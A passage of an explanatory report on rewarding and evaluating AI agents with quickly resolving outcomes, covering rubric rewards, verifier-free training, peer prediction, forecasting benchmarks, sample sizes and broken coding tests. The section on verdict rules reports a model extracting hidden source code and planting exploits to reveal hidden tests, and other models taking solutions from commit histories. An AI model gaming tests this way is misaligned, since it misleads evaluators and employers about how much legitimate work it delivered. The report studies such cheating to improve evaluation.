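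A judge model scores each segment on its searches, its treatment of evidence, its inferences, its probabilities and the accuracy of its summary. Each of these five subjects has three criteria worth up to 2 points, and the reward is the segment's score divided by the maximum of 30, so 22 points gives a reward of 0.73. If the judge finds a serious fault, such as an invented fact, the reward is −1 regardless of the other scores. A rule like this would have stopped the dangerous bicarbonate answer from getting half the reward.

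The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, first by imitation and then with the rubric. They tested it on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and on 126 Polymarket questions. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench | Polymarket questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Original model with summaries | Not tested | 0.193 |
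| After imitation training | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric rewards with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market price | Not reported | 0.134 |

The PPO version did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 and 0.205, but worse than the market. On ForecastBench, most of the improvement came from the rubric rewards. On the Polymarket questions, summaries and imitation improved the score by 0.059 and the rubric by at most another 0.015. Those questions cover only six days, so a few surprising events could explain a difference that small. When the agent worked without summaries, PPO training with the same rubric made its Polymarket forecasts worse than the original model's.

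The researchers compared different agent software, training stages and algorithms, but not different kinds of reward, so their results do not show whether the rubric works better than training the same agent on Brier scores. Chai and colleagues prove that segment rewards can make updates less noisy without changing their average direction, but only if each reward equals the final reward expected at that point. A rubric score does not necessarily meet this condition, so a developer would still need resolved outcomes to check whether it does.

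Their argument against outcome rewards is also open to question. They examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with faulty research or reasoning were right about as often as the others. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal such faults. But the result could also mean that some of the faults hardly affect the forecast, so penalising them would achieve little. Thirty questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

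### Training without a separate verifier

Sometimes a correct reference answer exists, but a simple program cannot recognise every way of writing it. Developers often use a second model to compare the trained model's answer with the reference. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriFree, a method that does not need the second model. The model being trained writes its reasoning and stops before the answer. The trainer then inserts the reference answer and uses the probability that the model would have written it as the reward.

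Suppose the model has a 30% chance of writing the reference answer after a certain line of reasoning. In ordinary RLVR, the model writes one answer and gets a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. With VeriFree, the reward is always 0.3. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree removes the variance that comes from sampling an answer, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The update also makes the reference answer more likely, in proportion to the reward. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples but the reference answer is 6, the model was unlikely to write 6, so the reward is low and this part of the update is small. Two earlier methods gave this part full weight however bad the reasoning was, which could teach a model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

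Zhou and colleagues trained models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with a model as verifier. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier. VeriFree therefore worked about as well as training with a verifier, without keeping a second model in memory.

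The two average rewards are equal only if just one wording of the answer is correct. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5, and the model has a 60% chance of writing 1.6 and a 30% chance of writing 8/5. It is right 90% of the time, but its reward is only 0.3. Zhou and colleagues found that accepting several forms of each answer improved results slightly. They also used only answers shorter than seven tokens. A model with a 90% chance of getting each token right would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a whole 200-token answer right. VeriFree also can't be used to settle a dispute over the answer, since it assumes the reference answer is correct.

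### Rewards when nobody knows the answer

When there is no reference answer, a trainer can score one judge's report against another's. The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays judges when their reports match, much as UMA fines those who vote with the minority. Output agreement rewards judges for saying what they expect others to say, so a judge with unusual but correct information may be paid less for reporting it.

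Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores a judge's report by how well it predicts another judge's report. Suppose two judges read a letter that an agent wrote. A judge who thinks the letter is good sees an 80% chance that the other will call it good, and a judge who thinks it is bad sees a 30% chance. The scheme treats reports of "good" and "bad" as forecasts of 80% and 30%, and scores them with the negative Brier score. If the other judge is honest, a judge who likes the letter scores −0.16 on average by saying so and −0.41 by lying.

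This requires the designer to know the 80% and 30% figures, and the judges to share those expectations. Even then, honest judges may not earn the most. They earn about −0.18 each on average, but if both judges call every letter good, each earns −0.04 every time. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes this kind of empty agreement as a persistent difficulty. The usual remedy is to compare reports across many similar tasks, so that giving the same report every time earns less.

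In Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, each judge gives an answer and predicts everyone else's. Judges are rewarded for answers that are more common than the group predicted. The designer doesn't need to know the judges' expectations, but the method assumes a large group whose members would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a self-resolving market, in which forecasters report probabilities in turn, each seeing the earlier reports. After each report, the market has a fixed probability of closing. The last forecast serves as a soft label for the outcome. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and earlier ones are rewarded for improving on the forecast before theirs. Suppose the final forecast is 80% and an earlier forecaster moved the estimate from 50% to 70%. Under the log score, with a weight of 0.8 on yes and 0.2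 on no, 50% scores −0.69 and 70% scores −0.53. That forecaster earns the difference, about 0.17.

The last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports and so should know the most. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that no one gains by lying if everyone else is honest, and repeating the previous forecast earns nothing. The proof assumes that forecasters reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and each have evidence that is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. It also requires enough informed people to report after each person who earns a reward.

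*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, points out that this scheme is closer to peer prediction than to an ordinary market, despite its name. A trainer could instead run an ordinary prediction market and pay traders according to its own final price. According to the survey, there is little reason to expect that to work, because the contracts would have no underlying value and the market would be a bubble. The survey discusses a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so their accuracy is no evidence that a market works when traders know it will pay out on its own price.

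Language models are unlikely to have the independent evidence that the self-resolving market requires, because they learn from much of the same text. In Kota's data, when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's usually was too. If ten copies of one model made forecasts in turn, the last would mostly receive the same evidence repeated. A shared mistake would look like a consensus, and the market would reward the copy that introduced it.

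## Measuring agents with outcomes that resolve quickly

A live benchmark measures an agent on outcomes that arrive within days. Its organisers publish new questions or tasks, the agent answers before anyone knows the results, and the organisers score the answers as the results come in. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes in its description of ForecastBench that this removes the risk of training contamination, because the answers do not exist yet.

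### Three live benchmarks

Each round of the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are market questions, taken from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The other half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. A new agent appears on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and on the main leaderboard after 50 days, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

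Agents that enter at different times answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of each market question by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. An agent that reports exactly that price scores 0, and a more accurate one averages below 0. The published index converts this adjusted score, d, into a number for which higher is better:

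index = 100 × (1 − √(d + C))

C is the average Brier score of the market prices across the benchmark's resolved market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed the benchmark's public data and calculated the index for the benchmark's human forecasters. Their Brier score was 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so d was −0.0173. In August 2026, C was 0.0769, which gave an index of 75.6. In April, the same forecasts had an index of 80.3 because C was lower, so index scores from different dates are not comparable.

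In *FutureX*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that also collects its questions and answers automatically, and tested 25 models and agents on it. It has four levels of difficulty, from choosing among a few options to answering open questions about volatile events. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice*, a third-party compilation, lists five agents that all used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their overall scores ranged from 45.3 to 60.9 out of 100, so the score depends heavily on the software around the model. The best agent, Milkyway, scored 71.43 on the easiest level, and the next best, MiroFlow, scored 64.29. These scores match 10 and 9 correct answers out of 14, so Milkyway's lead on that level may come from one question.

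Prophet Arena, from the University of Chicago, tests agents on unresolved prediction-market events and supplies news reports and market data about them. Agents can't memorise outcomes that haven't happened yet, but they can still score well without doing much forecasting by copying the market price, although a research head at OpenAI called Prophet Arena "the only benchmark that can't be hacked". ForecastBench also includes a market price with each market question, and Dominus measured how much this helps. Without the price, ForecastBench's own test models had a typical index of 51.5, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With the price they reached 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it unchanged.

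### How agents compare with skilled forecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In 2025 they still clearly outperformed language models on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

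In July 2026, the institute reported that several systems had probably done so. The best, from Cassi AI, combines several models with automated research. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so luck alone would often produce a gap as large as the one observed. On market questions, Cassi's system had an index of 76.6 in August, one point above the superforecasters.

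The human baseline in this comparison is old and small. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

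Metaculus avoids this problem in its FutureEval tournaments by having people and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of ten bots on 99 questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose the bot team by results on other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky answers to those 99.

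| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes/no question, a team that leads by 20 points gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.22 times as high as the other team did, and a team that leads by 1 point gave it one about 1.01 times as high. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% margin of roughly 6 points either way, so the bots could be somewhat better or worse than the professionals. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

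Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which has a larger field, for the first time. Two other AI systems came second and fifth. The best agents are therefore about as accurate as skilled people on questions that resolve within a few months, and the evidence does not show that either group is more accurate.

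Market prices are harder to beat. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against them and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price the forecasters saw, although Dominus describes the comparison as using the earlier price. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they were given.

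### How many outcomes a comparison needs

If a benchmark has n independent questions and the scores on single questions have a standard deviation of s, the 95% margin on the average is

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

On Turtel and colleagues' 1,265 test questions, the margin was about 0.0125 in Brier score, so s was about 0.23. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, reducing it to 0.005 would take 1,265 × (0.0125/0.005)², or about 7,900 questions.

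Scores vary less from question to question when forecasts are more accurate. FutureSearch reports a Brier score of 0.112 on its own backtest of 2,015 yes/no questions, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.120. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.19 across questions, so reducing the 95% margin of error to 0.005 would take about 5,800 similar questions.

These margins are large compared with the progress developers want to detect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 data, language models improved by about 0.016 Brier points a year. At that rate, a margin of 0.0125 equals more than nine months of progress, and a margin of 0.005 equals nearly four months.

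Comparing two agents takes far fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Suppose one forecasts 80% for an event and the other 85%. If the event happens, they score 0.04 and 0.0225. If it does not, they score 0.64 and 0.7225. The outcome changes each agent's score by at least 0.6 but changes the difference between their scores by only 0.1, so most of the luck cancels in the comparison.

The standard deviation of the difference between the two agents' scores is s√(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the scores. With s at 0.23 and r at 0.9, it is about 0.10, and a margin of 0.005 on the difference requires about 1,600 shared questions. If each agent answered a separate set, the same margin would require about 16,300 questions per agent. Sharing questions reduces the number needed by less when the agents make very different forecasts, because their scores are less correlated.

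Even when people and bots answer the same questions in FutureEval, 99 questions are too few to measure the gap between them. The interval for the spring gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies a spread of about 18 points per question. Metaculus would need about 800 questions to reduce the margin of error to the observed gap of 1.25 points.

### Related questions and short trading contests

All these figures assume independent questions. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions about 50 events, with ten questions on each, such as ten thresholds for the same company's revenue. If the scores on questions about the same event have a correlation of 0.3, the benchmark is worth

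500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 135

independent questions, and the true margin is 1.9 times as wide as a simple calculation suggests. Writing more questions about the same events barely helps. With 100 questions on each of the 50 events, the total is 5,000 but the effective number is only about 163. The same 5,000 questions spread over 500 events would be worth about 1,350.

When a developer compares two agents, the margin of error depends on how the differences in their scores are correlated across questions. The developer can account for this correlation by resampling whole events instead of single questions when calculating the margin. Dominus resampled single questions, so the significance tests may overstate the evidence where several questions depend on the same event.

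Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes a debate about why the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. Some experts argue that AI capabilities are all correlated, so the many misses between 2022 and 2026 may amount to one large error. If they are right, even hundreds of questions about AI would be a poor measure of a forecaster's general skill.

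Trading contests have the same weakness, and luck affects their results more. Suppose 20 agents with no skill trade for ten days, and each agent's daily return has a standard deviation of 2%. If their results are independent, the winner will typically finish about 12% above the group's average. An agent with a real advantage of 0.1% a day would need about 1,540 trading days, or six years, before that advantage exceeded the 95% margin of error. Holding many positions shortens this time only slightly if they all rise and fall with the same market.

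Profits from real markets need the same caution. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% between June and early September 2026. A trader with no skill who placed 100 independent even-money bets of $1,000 would gain 6% or more about 31% of the time, before fees. FutureSearch may have taken less risk than that, but the return alone doesn't show whether its trading was skilled.

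One of the developers behind Preseen, another forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, a roughly 55,000-fold gain and the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Someone who staked everything on 16 even-money bets in a row would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of doing slightly better, and an exchange's all-time ranking would put anyone that lucky near the top. Preseen's record in FutureEval is better evidence of skill. One of its bots forecast on nearly 300 questions in spring 2026 and came second among 173, well ahead of the average bot.

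### Whether next-day skill carries over to one-year skill

A benchmark of next-day forecasts may miss abilities that matter over a year. If a price rises by 0.05% a day on average but typically moves by 1% in either direction, the chance that it will be higher tomorrow is about 52%. The chance that it will be higher after 250 trading days is about 79%, because the small rises add up faster than the random moves.

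An agent that notices the trend reports 52% on the next-day question and 79% on the one-year question, while one that misses it reports 50% on both. Missing the trend worsens the expected Brier score by 0.02², or 0.0004, on the next-day question and by 0.29², or 0.084, on the one-year question. Quick outcomes are plentiful, but separating the two agents would take about 9,600 independent next-day questions, compared with only about 30 independent one-year questions.

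Evidence from people suggests that some forecasting skill carries over from near-term to longer-term questions. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in a 2015 study that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The same may not hold for an AI system, because it can score well on near-term questions by finding the latest figures quickly.

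Astral Codex Ten describes long-term forecasting by AI systems as an open problem. Researchers use short-term questions because they do not want to wait decades for results, and the one study of 25-year forecasts that the blog mentions covers only people. An ideal experiment would have a model forecast recent events without any information about them, but modern training text already contains too much of that information.

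Models that do well on one kind of forecasting question have done worse on others. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary questions. Models' results also varied by question type within ForecastBench. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that people were citing the preliminary leaderboard, which has only dataset questions, as evidence of parity with superforecasters. On market questions, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system at the time by 80.3 to 75.8.

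That lead disappeared within three months, so the preliminary board could also be read as an early sign of the change. But the two boards differ in their questions as well as their speed, and neither tests forecasts a year ahead. According to Dominus, the institute's analysis found that after 50 days market rankings had a stability of about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the top quarter stayed there. This supports the 50-day rule for comparing agents on similar questions, but not on questions that take longer to resolve.

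A direct test would have many agents make next-day and one-year forecasts on the same subjects, then check whether the agents' ranking on one predicts their ranking on the other. The rankings may well differ. AlphaBet's gain from training on several forecast dates was much larger for early forecasts than for those made just before an event closed, so a benchmark limited to the last few days would have missed most of that gain.

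### Whether passing tests predicts code that maintainers accept

Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, care whether a change works and whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the code. In August 2025, METR published a small study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and formatting.

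In a larger check in March 2026, METR had maintainers review patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the original human fixes. The agents could not revise their patches after review, as human contributors normally would, so the result measures first drafts. Newer models did better on both the tests and the maintainers' reviews, which suggests that the test score carried some information about the quality people wanted.

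A pass rate can still rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent passes 60% of the tasks and maintainers accept half of its passing patches, so 30% of its attempts are usable. Another passes 50%, but maintainers accept 70% of its passing patches, so 35% of its attempts are usable. The agent with the lower pass rate would be the better choice, assuming maintainers accept no patch that fails the tests.

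### When the verdict rule decides the result

Two evaluators can score the same attempts very differently if they count cheating differently. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. On METR's standard setup, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested before. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

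| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide. METR instead relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR ran the tests under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

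Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 30 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 40. Its score is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. Without the chance to cheat, the agent might have solved anywhere from none to all of the 40, so its honest ability lies between 30% and 70%. The 50% figure is right only if it would have solved half of them, as it did with the other 60. For an employer who wants to know how much legitimate work the agent delivered, the relevant figure is 30%.

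Faulty tests can distort a score even when no agent cheats. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no legitimate solution could pass any of them, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

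Five months later, OpenAI withdrew that advice. Scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and together judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set.

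OpenAI found four main faults. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and some descriptions left out requirements that an agent could not reasonably infer. Other descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which favours the agent. The engineers saw weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

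The best score, 80.3%, shows that models were passing broken tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, solving only the sound ones would give at most 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the best score came from broken tasks. On the engineers' count, at least 14.4 points did. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

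Removing the broken tasks would make the score easier to interpret but leave fewer tasks for comparing agents. If 30% are broken, about 510 of the 731 would remain, and the 95% margin of error at an 80% pass rate would be about 3.5 percentage points. OpenAI now recommends writing new tasks specifically for testing, which would avoid some faults that come from reusing old code changes.

### How to read a fast score

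Readers need enough detail alongside a fast score to tell whether a higher score came from a better model, better software around the model or a larger budget. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps, including missing descriptions of this software. None of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of running them.

A report of forecasting results should include the score of a simple alternative on the same questions, such as the market price or a constant 50%. It should also give the number of separate events behind the questions, the margin of error and the share of questions that never resolved. For coding tasks, the report should describe how the evaluator treated cheating and broken tests, and give the scores under the other reasonable rules. If two agents swap ranks when the rule changes, the result is stronger evidence about the rule than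 about the agents.

A developer who tests more versions of an agent and picks the best also tends to overestimate it more. Suppose 20 equally good versions answer the same 1,265 questions, with the spread and correlation assumed earlier. By luck, the best will look about 0.004 Brier points better than the average, which is about three months of progress at the 2025 rate. With a live benchmark, the developer can easily correct for this by scoring the winner again on next week's questions.

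Collecting more quick outcomes is enough when the only problem is a wide margin of error. It does not help when the decision depends on something those outcomes leave out, such as whether a patch is still easy to maintain after a year. A developer choosing which version to test next can reasonably act on a fast score, since a mistake does little harm and the next round may reveal it. Someone who plans to rely on an agent's one-year forecasts, or let it merge code without review, should first wait for the long-term outcomes of at least a sample of its work.

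The agent will probably be out of date when the slow outcomes arrive. But they can still show whether the agents that led on the fast score also led a year later, which helps a developer decide how far to trust the fast score for the next agent. Recording a few hundred one-year forecasts alongside the daily ones takes little extra work, but the developer has to start early enough to have the results when they are needed.
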